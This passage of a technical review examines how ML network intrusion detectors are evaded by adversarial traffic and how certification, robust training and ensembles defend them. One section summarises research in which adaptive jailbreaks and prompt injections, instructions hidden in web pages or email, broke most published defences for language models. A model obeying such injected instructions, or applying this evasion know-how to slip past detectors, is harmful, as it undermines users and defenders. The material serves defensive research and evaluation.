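Flags are another gap in the certificate's coverage. Even if all 200 copies used to estimate p get the same label, the radius at σ = 0.25 is only 0.456. But switching on a flag changes its value by 1, or by at least 2 if the developer standardises it. Li calls the certificate conservative for flags because an attacker within the radius can't switch one on, but this also means the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who does.

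Language models also make the method slow. Certifying 160 flows at three noise levels took one to two hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 7 to 15 seconds per certificate. At that rate, certifying 10 million flows a day would take roughly 900 to 1,700 such processors. Each certified radius also has up to a 0.1% chance of being too large.

### CertTA: certifying changes to packets

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertTA*, certify against padding, delays and changes such as inserting dummy packets. The method works in three main steps:

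1. Make many random copies of a flow, using variations that account for these kinds of attack.
2. Classify the copies with a detector trained for this procedure, and take the most common label.
3. Use that label's share to calculate which combinations of changes cannot overturn it.

The allowed changes now describe traffic instead of separate columns, so the certificate can take account of the side effects of an added packet.

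Random deletion, a simpler form of smoothing, shows how a certificate can be measured in packets. The defender makes many copies of a flow and deletes each packet with probability d. If the attacker inserts k packets, a share dᵏ of the copies lose all of them, and these copies follow the same distribution as copies of the original flow. If the detector labels a share p of the original's copies malicious, it must also label at least dᵏ × p of the altered flow's copies malicious.

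With d = 0.9 and p = 0.99, this lower bound is 0.53 for six inserted packets and 0.47 for seven, so the defender can certify robustness to six inserted packets, whatever they contain. But an original flow of 10 packets keeps only one packet on average, and the detector must still recognise the attack. With d = 0.5, the defender can't use this bound to certify robustness to even one inserted packet.

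Yan and colleagues tested CertTA on two datasets, CICDOH20 and TIISSRC23, with six detectors that read flow statistics, packet sequences or raw bytes. They report that its guarantees were much stronger than those from equal noise, BARS or RS-Del (a random-deletion method), with very little loss of performance on clean traffic. The test used three attacks that combine several kinds of change, which suits CertTA because it was designed for such combinations.

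They also combined CertTA with anomaly detectors. The certificate should cover small changes, and the anomaly detector should flag large ones because they make the traffic look abnormal. This constrains the attacker only if the anomaly detector catches changes just beyond the certified limit without raising too many false alarms. One of the detectors was Kitsune, which Han and colleagues had evaded by adding packets and delays.

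Reproducing the main comparison for one detector and one dataset takes about six hours of computing, and repeating every experiment may take several weeks. These times include training and generating attacks, so they don't measure how long CertTA would take to certify a flow in use. The certificate also covers only the kinds of change it models, such as padding or delaying the packets of one flow, and not, for example, splitting an intrusion across several connections.

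### Decision trees that account for the attacker's costs

Robust decision trees are an approach that did not come from image research. Ordinary training chooses the threshold that best separates the training records. Robust training chooses the threshold that works best when an attacker moves records across it wherever the permitted changes allow. The developer can set a different limit for each feature and direction, for example by letting the attacker add bytes but not remove them.

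Suppose the training data contain 100 malicious and 100 harmless flows, and the attacker can add up to 3,000 bytes to a flow but can't change the server's reply.

| Rule for flagging a flow | Errors without an attack | Errors under the worst permitted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Client sent fewer than 5,000 bytes | 8 | 78 |
| Server sent fewer than 300 bytes | 22 | 22 |

Ordinary training selects the first rule, which misses 4 malicious flows and flags 4 harmless ones. But padding can push 70 of the malicious flows it catches across the threshold. Robust training selects the second rule, which makes 14 more errors on unaltered traffic.

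For a single tree, a program can also prove that no permitted change to a given malicious record will evade detection. It follows both branches wherever the attacker could cross a threshold, and the record is safe if every end point it reaches is labelled malicious. An exact proof for a forest can be slow because there may be many combinations of end points across the trees to check.

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) builds such costs into training. Across four benchmark datasets, it reports models that were 1.25 times as robust as the best earlier method for boosted trees and 1.7 times as robust for random forests. Those tests used the strongest attack with full knowledge of the model and an image-style limit on changes. In a test on Twitter spam, one model was 10.6 times as robust against an adaptive attacker. These ratios don't give the share of attacks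 the models would stop, and the Twitter result doesn't show that costs chosen for spam would suit network traffic. GROOT, an algorithm by Vos and Verwer, also lets the developer set limits for each feature, and speeds up training by using a formula for the worst case at each split.

### Monotone detectors

A certificate can also cover every possible input instead of one record at a time. A detector is monotone in a feature if raising that feature can never lower the malicious score. If this holds for every feature that an attacker can change by adding traffic, and added traffic only raises those features, then no amount of it can hide an attack that the detector would otherwise flag, so the guarantee needs no radius.

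As a small example, take a detector that counts each outside machine's failed logins and page visits over ten minutes. It computes

score = 3 × failed logins − page visits

and flags scores above 8. An attacker with four failed logins and one page visit scores 11. Three more page visits lower the score to 8, and the attacker gets through. These visits work like the innocent words that spammers add to their messages.

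A monotone version can't treat page visits as evidence that a machine is harmless. If it flags any machine with at least three failed logins, an attacker can't escape detection by visiting more pages. But it also raises more false alarms. Suppose 30 of 1,000 harmless machines have at least three failed logins, and 24 of those 30 are in busy offices and also visit many pages. The original rule flags the other 6, while the monotone rule flags all 30. Raising the threshold to eight failed logins might bring the number back to 6, but attackers could then make seven guesses every ten minutes without being flagged.

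Monotonicity is harder to use with flow records, because an attacker can lower the mean packet size by adding packets and lower the packet rate by adding delays. A detector that must resist added packets is therefore limited in how it can use averages, even if they help identify attacks. It can use totals, or counts such as the number of packets over 1,000 bytes, but a slower attack may stay below the threshold in each time window.

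Wang and colleagues object that global methods don't measure how close a particular record is to the decision boundary and can't certify live traffic after deployment. Distance from the boundary matters to an operator who wants to know which classifications are fragile. The objection about live traffic matters less for monotonicity, because a property proved for every input also holds for new traffic, as long as the model and its feature calculations don't change.

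## Does any defence work across model types?

An organisation may run a neural network on one part of its traffic and boosted trees on another, and would prefer one defence for both. Adversarial training comes closest to meeting that need. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) applied it to a wide range of models and cut the average attack success rate by more than half. But the models were trained on the same eight attacks later used to test them, so the result is little evidence of how well they would resist attacks they had never seen.

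An attack built on one model may also fool another, some model types may resist attacks better than others without any defence, and a single defence may improve every type. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one doesn't establish the others. For example, a random forest that withstands adversarial examples built on a neural network may still fail against an attack designed for forests, and we couldn't tell from either result whether a defence would help it.

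### Which defences can tree models use?

Random forests and boosted trees have no usable gradient, so a defence that relies on one has no direct version for them.

| Defence | What it needs from the model | Can trees use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | A softmax output and training by gradient | No |
| Penalties on sensitive layers | Layers | No |
| Adversarial training with PGD | A gradient to find the training examples | Only with examples from another model |
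| Feature squeezing or autoencoder cleaning | Predictions | Yes |
| Randomised smoothing with equal noise | Labels for noisy copies | Yes |
| Voting | Predictions from several models | Yes |

Training a model on adversarial examples made for a different model may not help. When Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a forest on PGD examples from a neural network, the forest's accuracy on realistically altered malware barely changed. Robust decision trees don't need borrowed examples because their training method calculates the worst permitted change at each threshold.

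Randomised smoothing works with trees because it only counts the model's answers on noisy copies of an input. For example, a tree might flag any flow with more than 40 packets. If a flow has 46 packets and the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 5 packets, the tree flags a fraction Φ(6/5) = 0.885 of the noisy copies. The certified radius is 5 × Φ⁻¹(0.885) = 6 packets, exactly the distance to the threshold. With hundreds of trees and dozens of features, that distance is harder to find directly, but the counting works the same way.

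A defence that can run on a tree may still not help it. For example, smoothing may leave an ordinary forest with little or no certified radius, as it may with other detectors.

### How an attack carries from one model to another

The attack on the two-feature detector from the first section shows how an attack can transfer to a tree. With ε = 0.15, the attacker slowed a malicious flow from 600 to 450 packets per second and padded its packets. Suppose one tree flags flows above 500 packets per second and another flags flows above 400. Both catch the original flow, but the first misses the altered one. The attacker needed no knowledge of either tree. The attack transferred because the detector and the first tree both used a high packet rate as a sign of an attack, and the change was large enough to cross the boundaries of both.

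Alatawi measured how often this happens across fifteen models. The data came from a subset of NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several intrusion datasets in NetFlow, a common format for flow records. The subset had 6.3 million records, 82% of them harmless, and covered twenty categories of attack. Alatawi built all the adversarial examples on one neural network, then tested them on that network and fourteen other models, including forests, boosted trees, linear models and a second neural network.

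The PGD, FGSM and DeepFool attacks transferred especially well, with median success rates between 82% and 88% across the models. DeepFool looks for a short path across the decision boundary. HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's final label, averaged 53%, and the version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that limits Euclidean distance averaged 47%. JSMA was among the least successful.

These rates probably overstate the danger, because Alatawi changed the rescaled features without enforcing protocol rules. Alatawi describes the experiment as testing the models' sensitivity, not attacks that could exist as packets. In Grini and colleagues' tests, PGD lost most of its effect on a random forest once they discarded invalid records, but JSMA stayed effective against another model. The attacks that transfer best in an unrestricted test may therefore be the least useful on a real network.

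Attacks can also transfer erratically between two very similar models. In *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks*, Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues (2021) used two convolutional networks, with nine and fifteen convolutional layers. They trained both on three datasets: N-BaIoT (botnet and ordinary traffic from nine internet-connected devices), legitimate and malware-generated domain names, and internet measurements from RIPE Atlas. They counted an attack as transferable if it fooled the second network more than half the time.

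They conclude that adversarial examples usually don't transfer. But in 58 of their 95 combinations, the two networks were trained on different datasets. For example, they took an attack made for a botnet detector and tried it on a detector of malicious domain names. The two networks had learned different tasks, so the attack was likely to fail. Such failures are weak evidence about a real attacker, who would build a surrogate for the target's own task.

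When both networks learned from the same data, the attack worked on its source network in 35 combinations, and its examples passed the 50% mark on the other network in six. The results show no clear pattern:

| Data | Direction | Attack | Target fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-BaIoT | Shallow to deep | JSMA, large steps | 100% |
| N-BaIoT | Deep to shallow | JSMA, large steps | 0% |
| N-BaIoT | Deep to shallow | JSMA, small steps | 99.6% |
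| Domain names | Deep to shallow | Repeated FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 41% |
| Domain names | Deep to shallow | Repeated FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 100% |
| Domain names | Shallow to deep | Repeated FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 0% |

Reversing the direction or changing the step size could turn an attack that always failed into one that always succeeded. An attacker who can try several settings needs only one that works, so the low average success rate should not reassure a defender much. Nowroozi and colleagues tested each attack on 250 examples and included no tree models, so their results can't show how often attacks that fool neural networks also fool tree models.

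### Are some model types harder to fool?

Alatawi's detection rates can be used to calculate how well each undefended model resisted the attacks. The test contained 230,879 unaltered attack records and 205,224 adversarial ones. The random forest caught 97% of the unaltered records (about 224,000) and 65% of the two groups combined (about 283,500). It therefore caught about 59,500 of the adversarial records, or 29%.

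The same calculation gives the other success rates in the table, and the balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of attacks and harmless traffic classified correctly) gives the false alarm rates. Because the published figures have only two decimals, each result could be off by about two percentage points.

| Model | Type | Unaltered attacks caught | Adversarial records missed | False alarms, unaltered traffic |
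|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the attacks | Neural network | 92% | 82% | 2% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Neural network | 91% | 32% | 1% |
| Random forest | Forest | 97% | 71% | 1% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 97% | 52% | 1% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 98% | 25% | 6% |
| Logistic regression | Linear | 78% | 45% | 16% |

Models of the same type differed as much as models of different types. One neural network missed 82% of the adversarial records and the other missed 32%, although the attacker had an advantage against the first because the examples were built on it. The two boosted-tree models differed by 27 points, even though neither was used to build the examples. These results therefore don't support general claims that boosted trees are robust or that forests are fragile.

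LightGBM's low miss rate also came with more false alarms. A model that flags traffic more readily will catch more altered attacks, even if it has learned nothing useful about them. A fair comparison would set the models' thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate.

A different test seems to reverse the ranking of the models. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi trained four models on CICIDS2017 and attacked them with examples from a separate multilayer perceptron. They kept feature values within the ranges seen in training and corrected impossible combinations of TCP flags. They also ran HopSkipJump on a smaller sample. The table shows accuracy on all traffic.

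| Model | Unaltered | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.05 | HopSkipJump, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.9% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 81.7% |
| Logistic regression | 96.1% | 82.2% | 70.0% | 90.9% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 98.2% | 69.3% | 30.8% | 92.1% |
| Convolutional network | 94.1% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 83.3% |

The forest scored 80.49% under both FGSM and PGD at all three budgets tested, and Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi conclude that it was consistently stable. But about 80% of the flow records in CICIDS2017 are harmless, so a forest that labelled every altered record harmless would also score about 80% while missing every attack.

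Their results on newer data make this explanation more plausible. On one day of traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the forest was 72.0% accurate before any attack, and 72.6% of the records were harmless. Under attack, its accuracy changed by no more than 0.01 points. A detector that already misses nearly all attacks can lose almost no accuracy when somebody disguises them. The accuracy figures alone can't show whether the forest was missing that many.

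The mix of traffic can even reverse a ranking. If only 27% of the records in a dataset were harmless, a forest that labelled everything harmless would score 27% and look like the most fragile model instead of the steadiest, even though it behaved the same way in both tests. Reporting the share of altered attacks it catches, alongside its false-alarm rate, would show that it was labelling everything harmless.

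The models' ranking depends on the attack, as the HopSkipJump column shows. The perceptron did by far the worst under PGD but lost only 6 points under HopSkipJump, while the forest lost 18, more than any other model. PGD used gradients from a surrogate of the perceptron's own type, which gave the forest an advantage. A fair comparison would attack each model type with the best method available for it. For a forest, that means searching its thresholds or querying it repeatedly.

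Testers can also add random noise of the same size as the attack's changes. If the noise lowers a forest's accuracy as much as the adversarial examples do, the forest can't handle values that differ slightly from recorded traffic, and the attack has exposed no weakness beyond that. For example, the forest may have learned to split at exactly zero on a feature that is usually zero, so any small increase changes its answer. Training on noisy copies of the records might then help as much as adversarial training.

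### Does voting help?

Earlier studies disagree on whether ensembles of different models are more robust than single models. Ensembles seem promising because their members can be of any type and have different weaknesses, and an attacker has to fool most of them instead of one. As Alatawi recounts, Rigaki and Garcia compared decision trees, support vector machines, forests and voting ensembles under FGSM and JSMA, and found that the ensembles weren't necessarily more robust than single models. Debicha and colleagues tested a similar range of models under FGSM and PGD and found that ensembles helped.

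Simple arithmetic shows how both results are possible. Suppose nine models vote, each makes mistakes independently, and the majority decides:

| Chance that the attack fools one model | Chance that it fools the majority |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
| 45% | 38% |
| 55% | 62% |
| 80% | 98% |

Majority voting among several detectors helps against attacks that fool fewer than half of them and hurts against attacks that fool more than half. Both effects are smaller in practice because real detectors share weaknesses.

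Alatawi's ensembles followed this pattern closely. They combined nine of the models that did best on unaltered traffic, including forests, boosted trees and neural networks. PGD fooled the ensembles 98% of the time and FGSM 95%. JSMA, which transferred poorly to single models, succeeded 13% of the time, and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that limits how much any one feature can change succeeded 9%.

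On average over the eight attacks, a simple majority vote missed 60% of the adversarial records, averaging the models' probabilities missed 55%, and a further model trained to combine their answers missed 52%. Individually, the nine models missed about 55% on average, by the calculation used for the earlier table. Combining them therefore barely helped overall, and an operator would have done better to use LightGBM or the perceptron alone. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi suggest mixed ensembles as a defence against transfer, but Alatawi's results support this only for attacks that most of the models would resist anyway.

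### Adversarial training across fifteen models

Alatawi then retrained the individual models on a mix of clean and adversarial records to classify each record as normal, attack or adversarial. An adversarial record counted as a successful evasion only if the model labelled it normal.

After retraining, the attacks' average success rate fell from 56% to 25%. This is the best evidence that one defence can help many model types, because the method was the same for all of them and any model that can learn from labelled records can use it. But the benefit depended on the attack. PGD succeeded 5% of the time and FGSM 3%, while ZOO, which estimates gradients from repeated queries, succeeded 44% of the time. The version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that limits the largest change to any one feature succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 9% against the ordinary ensembles.

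Results are also mixed in the earlier studies that Alatawi cites. Martins and colleagues found that adversarial training helped in tests of six classifiers and four attacks. Fu and colleagues found that it helped three kinds of neural network against FGSM. But Piplai and colleagues found that it was not very effective for a detector based on a generative adversarial network, even against FGSM.

Alatawi's final system is an ensemble of only LightGBM models, the type that did best after adversarial training. Some members train on different samples of the data, and others train mainly on earlier mistakes. The ensemble reduced the attack success rate to zero for seven of the eight attacks and to 27% for ZOO, an average of about 3%.

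To compare the defences, Alatawi combines three measures into a Robustness Index:

RI = (BA + F1 − ASR + 1) / 3

BA is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of records labelled correctly in each class. For each class, F1 combines that share with the share of predictions of that class that are correct, and then averages the results across classes. Both measures include the adversarial records. ASR is the attack success rate. The index runs from 0 to 1.

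| Models | BA | F1 | ASR | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, average | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Adversarially trained, average | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Adversarially trained LightGBM ensemble | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

The paper's abstract gives the undefended success rate as 0.41, but the correct figure appears to be 0.56. With 0.41, the index would be 0.73, not the reported 0.68, and the success rates calculated from the detection figures for all fifteen models average 0.56. The correction makes the improvement larger than the abstract claims.

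The index can be misleading. A model that flagged every record as an attack would have an attack success rate (ASR) of 0, a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.23 on this test data. Its index would be 0.58, higher than those of two of the real models, whose published results give roughly 0.54 and 0.37. An evasion also counts more than once, because it lowers balanced accuracy and F1 as well as raising the ASR. The comparison between defended and undefended models is also inexact, because the undefended models had two possible labels and the defended ones had three.

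LightGBM reached an index of 0.95 with adversarial training alone, so the ensemble added only 0.03. Most of the advantage over the average came from choosing LightGBM. The 3% success rate therefore applies to one well-chosen tree model and can't be used to predict how an adversarially trained neural network or linear model would perform.

### Has the model learned the attack or the tool?

A bigger doubt about these results is that the models may have learned to recognise traces of the attack software instead of disguised intrusions. The training and test examples came from the same eight attacks, with the same settings and source network.

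Alatawi's second-stage classifier shows that such traces exist. When the system labels a record adversarial, this classifier identifies the attack that produced it. It was right 97% of the time in the test and made almost no mistakes on FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO. Alatawi notes that the test covered only eight attacks and doesn't show that the classifier can recognise others.

Some traces could be as simple as a fractional packet count. Real flows have whole numbers of packets, but a gradient attack on rescaled features can produce a flow with 10.3. Trees are well suited to finding such values, because two thresholds can separate 10.3 from both 10 and 11. This would help explain why LightGBM did so well, though Alatawi didn't test for it. An attacker who sent real packets would never leave this trace, so a detector that relied on it would lose its advantage on a working network.

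Carlini and Wagner found the same weakness in detectors built for images. For network traffic, a tester could leave one of the eight attacks out of training and see whether the model still catches it. Building the test examples on a different network, or on LightGBM itself through repeated queries, would make the test harder still. Alatawi proposes future tests with unseen attack types and protocol rules.

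Nowroozi and colleagues provide a small test of whether protection against one attack carries over to another. They retrained the shallow domain-name network on examples from repeated FGSM with ε = 0.01. The success rate of L-BFGS, an attack that uses numerical optimisation to search for a small change, fell from 63% to 0.1%. But after they retrained the N-BaIoT network on JSMA examples, L-BFGS succeeded 20.1% of the time, although it hadn't fooled the original network at all. The paper labels the figures after retraining as test accuracy, but its discussion makes sense only if they are attack success rates.

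### Changing the structure of the detector

A defender can replace a detector with one the attacker doesn't expect, instead of training it differently. Nowroozi and colleagues replaced the target convolutional network with an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. The success rate of the JSMA attack fell from 99.6% to 23.6%, and that of the L-BFGS attack fell from 63% to 0.1%. They suggest using this mismatch between the expected and actual model as a defence.

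Keeping the model type secret protects the detector only while the attacker uses the wrong type of surrogate. An attacker who suspects an LSTM can train one, or can look for examples that fool several types of surrogate at once. The test covered two attack settings, neither adapted to the new target. Secrecy may still delay an attacker, but it doesn't make either model type more robust.

Another way to change the structure is hierarchical classification, which splits one large decision into a series of smaller ones. For example, a first classifier might separate floods from other traffic, and a second might identify the kind of flood. Each can use the features that matter most for its own decision, so a change that causes an error in one may not affect another. The method does not require gradients, so a developer could build it from trees, neural networks or both.

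McCarthy, Ghadafi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against adversarial machine learning attacks using hierarchical learning*, developed a defence of this kind for a classifier that recognises several types of network attack. Even when they limited the perturbation to one feature and a size of 0.02, so that the altered traffic should still work, 90.25% of the attacks evaded the original classifier. They report that the hierarchical version withstood the crafted attacks and was about as accurate as the original on unaltered traffic.

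The idea is promising because it reduces what an attacker can exploit without depending on one type of model. But a hierarchy has a weak point that a single classifier lacks. If the first decision labels an intrusion harmless and the system stops there, the intrusion never reaches the later classifiers. An attacker who knows the structure can concentrate on that first decision, so a test of the defence has to include such an attacker.

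## What must a robustness claim state?

A robustness claim must state which kinds of change to the input were tested and how hard the tester tried to break the model, because the result depends on both. A model can withstand one kind of change and fail against another. The claim "the model is robust to adversarial attacks" specifies neither the change nor the effort, so nobody can check it.

### Resisting one change, failing against another

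Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple artificial task, no single model can resist several kinds of change at once. Each input in the task has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, and many weak features that are only slightly correlated with the label.

Suppose there are 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 when the label is +1. Their sum averages 20 with a standard deviation of 10, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.4 lowers the average sum to −20, which makes the classifier wrong 97.7% of the time. The same attack moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.6, so it doesn't affect a classifier that uses that feature alone. An attacker whose changes across all features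 can total at most 2 can defeat this second classifier by moving the strong feature from 1 to −1, but can lower the average sum of the weak features only from 20 to 18, which barely affects the first classifier. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

Real images allow a better compromise. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10 against three kinds of change. A spread change moves every colour value by up to 4/255. A concentrated change moves the values by a combined total of up to 2,000/255, enough to move about eight of them across their whole range. A rotation turns the picture by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to 3 pixels. The table shows accuracy when the attacker picks the more damaging of two kinds of change for each picture.

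| Training and attacker | Spread or concentrated | Spread or rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on spread changes only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Trained on both kinds | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Trained on both kinds, attacker mixes them in one picture | 58.0% | 56.0% |

The network trained only on spread changes had 71.0% accuracy against those changes alone, but this figure does not reflect its weakness against the other two. Training on both kinds helped a great deal, but an attacker who combined a smaller rotation with smaller colour changes still did better than one who could use only one kind of change. A network attacker can also combine changes, for example by padding every packet slightly and adding one long delay to the same flow.

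*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 figures might fall if the attacks used more random restarts. Tramèr and Boneh report 20 restarts for their gradient attacks on that dataset, so the objection may not apply.

Adversarial training, despite its good reputation, can produce the same false security as defences with obfuscated gradients. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests on handwritten digits, a network trained against three kinds of change had only 52% accuracy under attacks that need no gradient. The network had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold, so a pixel at zero had no gradient, although a large enough change to it still affected the answer.

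### Attacks the developer did not foresee

A developer can train a model against several known attacks, but a real attacker may invent another. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested them with eight attacks, including artificial fog and snow that the attack program arranged to mislead the model as much as possible. They scored each model against each attack, and a score of 100 means the model did as well as models trained specifically against that attack.

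| Training against spread changes | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score, spread changes | Average score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Up to 4 brightness steps | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Up to 32 brightness steps | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training improved the average score against all the attacks. Training with a larger budget raised the score on the usual test but lowered the average against the other attacks, so someone who saw only the usual test would have chosen the wrong model. Among models trained against a single kind of change, the one trained against changes limited by Euclidean length had the best average, 50.7. Adding spread changes to that training doubled the computation and raised the average only to 50.9.

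The paper's 2023 version, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, expands the test to nineteen attacks. Its main score is the average accuracy under eight of them. A standard network trained against spread changes of 8/255 had 38.9% accuracy against spread changes of 4/255 but averaged 10.0% on the eight attacks. A newer network without adversarial training had 0.0% accuracy against the same spread changes but averaged 19.2% on the eight attacks. The ranking of the two networks therefore depends on the test, although they also differ in design and training data. The best model averaged about 28%.

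Kaufmann and colleagues found some methods that protect more broadly. On CIFAR-10, mixing training pictures with other patterns raised the average from 41.4% to 47.4% for a network that also received adversarial training. They report a larger gain, from 21.4% to 51.1%, for a method that learns to generate several kinds of change. But elsewhere in the paper they report 41% to 46% for ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, so that gain may be much smaller than it appears.

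### How a weak attack flatters a defence

Specifying the kind of change an attacker can make doesn't settle the result either, because one attacker may be much better than another at finding a change that works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences for large language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce content its developer forbids. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads for a user.

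Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, often from tests with a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They used gradients, random search, reinforcement learning and a contest with over 500 human participants. One defence, MetaSecAlign, trains a model to ignore injected instructions. The reported success rate of attacks against it rose from 2% in a fixed test to 96% under an adaptive search. PIGuard, a separate classifier that screens the model's input, did better than most, but attacks against it still succeeded 71% of the time.

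The search program attacked successfully in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives an automated test may therefore still fail against an expert attacker.

These percentages don't predict how often ordinary attackers would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power and chose a promising method for each defence. They acknowledge that screening classifiers can still stop unsophisticated attackers. But what happened to the image defences published before 2020 has now happened with a new kind of model. They conclude that a test can't prove a defence robust and can only show that a serious effort failed to break it. A robustness claim should therefore describe the effort made to break the defence.

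### The items a claim needs

Each item in the table can change the result, as tests described in earlier sections show.

| Item | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Source, date, and how the developer split and cleaned it | Copies of one record appear in both training and test data |
| Input | Features, extraction software and scaling | The same ε allows 12 extra seconds or 120, depending on the longest flow in the data |
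| Model | Type and training method | A forest looks robust because PGD has no gradient to follow |
| Allowed changes | Limits in packets, bytes and seconds, or in brightness steps | The test uses records that no traffic could produce |
| Attacker's knowledge and effort | Access to the model, features and outputs; number of queries; computing time | Kitsune misses 36% or 98% of altered port scans, depending on whether the attacker knows its features |
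| Attack method | Whether the tester designed it for this defence, and whether the altered object still works | The defence has learned traces of one attack program |
| Performance without an attack | Accuracy, or the share of ordinary attacks caught | A detector that already misses nearly everything looks stable |
| False alarms | Their rate, and their number per day at the expected base rate | A phishing detector scores 92% under attack but flags 59% of legitimate addresses |

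A robustness claim should describe the attack effort in more detail than most papers do. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that developers of new attacks compare them with older ones under different settings and with different numbers of calls to the model. This can make the new attack look better than it is. Testing a defence with a badly tuned attack similarly makes the defence look stronger than it is.

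When a tester uses several attacks, the claim should also state how their results were combined. Suppose three attacks each fool a detector on 20 of 100 malicious flows, each on different flows. The detector's accuracy averaged over the three attacks is 80%, but an attacker who uses the best attack for each flow evades it on 60 flows, so its accuracy against that attacker is 40%. Alatawi reports an average success rate over eight attacks, which may understate what an attacker with all eight could do.

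### Two claims that a reader could test

For an image classifier, "the model is robust to adversarial attacks" could become the following, using the figures for the leading CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench list:

> This adversarially trained neural network correctly labels 93.68% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures, published in 2009, and 73.71% when an attacker who knows the whole network can change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The attacker supplies the image file directly. The second figure comes from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and the ranking listed no stronger attack on this network in April 2026. That figure does not cover rotations, patches or larger changes.

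Anyone with the classifier can repeat this test. The claim gives no false-alarm rate because the classifier chooses between ten kinds of object, none of which counts as an alarm. A claim about a classifier that screens uploads for forbidden pictures would need to include that rate.

A claim about a flow-based detector has to be longer. The figures in this one are invented:

> This detector uses boosted trees to classify flows from 60 CICFlowMeter statistics. Its developers trained it on traffic from one company's office network, recorded from January to March 2026, and tested it on traffic from June. The attacker controls one office computer and knows which statistics and type of model the detector uses, but can't see the alarms. The attacker can add up to 50 packets to a flow, pad packets to 1,500 bytes and delay each by up to 2 seconds. A separate team spent two weeks designing an attack.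 The team replayed 1,000 altered password-guessing flows against a test server and confirmed that the server processed every guess. The detector flagged 710 of them, compared with 940 of 1,000 unaltered ones. It also flagged 500 of 1 million harmless flows. At 10 million flows a day, 0.1% of them malicious, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms daily.

A reader can now see what would refute the claim and what it doesn't cover. It excludes floods, other companies' networks and an attacker who waits ten seconds between packets. The reader can also use the sample sizes to work out how precise the figures are. With 710 of 1,000 altered flows detected, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, assuming the flows are independent.

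Estimating the false-alarm rate requires a much larger sample. If the developers had tested only 2,000 harmless flows and seen no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 3/2,000, or 0.15%, at 95% confidence. On this network, that would be about 15,000 false alarms a day. A test on a few thousand records can't show that a detector is practical, even if the detector makes no mistakes on them.

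### How much should the attacker know?

Like McCarthy and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues borrow cryptography's assumption that the attacker knows how the system works, because a test should measure the strength of the defence rather than the limits of one attacker. They also assume ample computing power. A defence that an attacker can break in a day on rented processors isn't secure in practice, unlike a code that would take longer to break than any computer could run.

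Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues challenge this way of choosing threats in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they worked with industry and couldn't identify a real attacker who had used gradients to build adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies their argument to network intrusion, which wasn't their main subject. An outsider can't see a deployed detector's gradients, operators don't design detectors to answer outsiders' queries, and the features constrain each other. The paper therefore regards defences against gradient attacks as a poor use of money, and cites Apruzzese and colleagues' view that simple, blind changes to traffic are the most practical attacks.

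This is a good argument against spending the whole security budget on gradient attacks, but the lack of evidence that attackers use them is harder to interpret. Operators can't tell from an altered flow how the attacker chose the change, and they don't record the evasions they fail to notice. An attacker may also reach the same result without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable* (2025) makes this point about malware. Its attack uses gradients to pick promising changes, while a real attacker could try random changes and keep the best. That takes more attempts, and each may raise an alarm.

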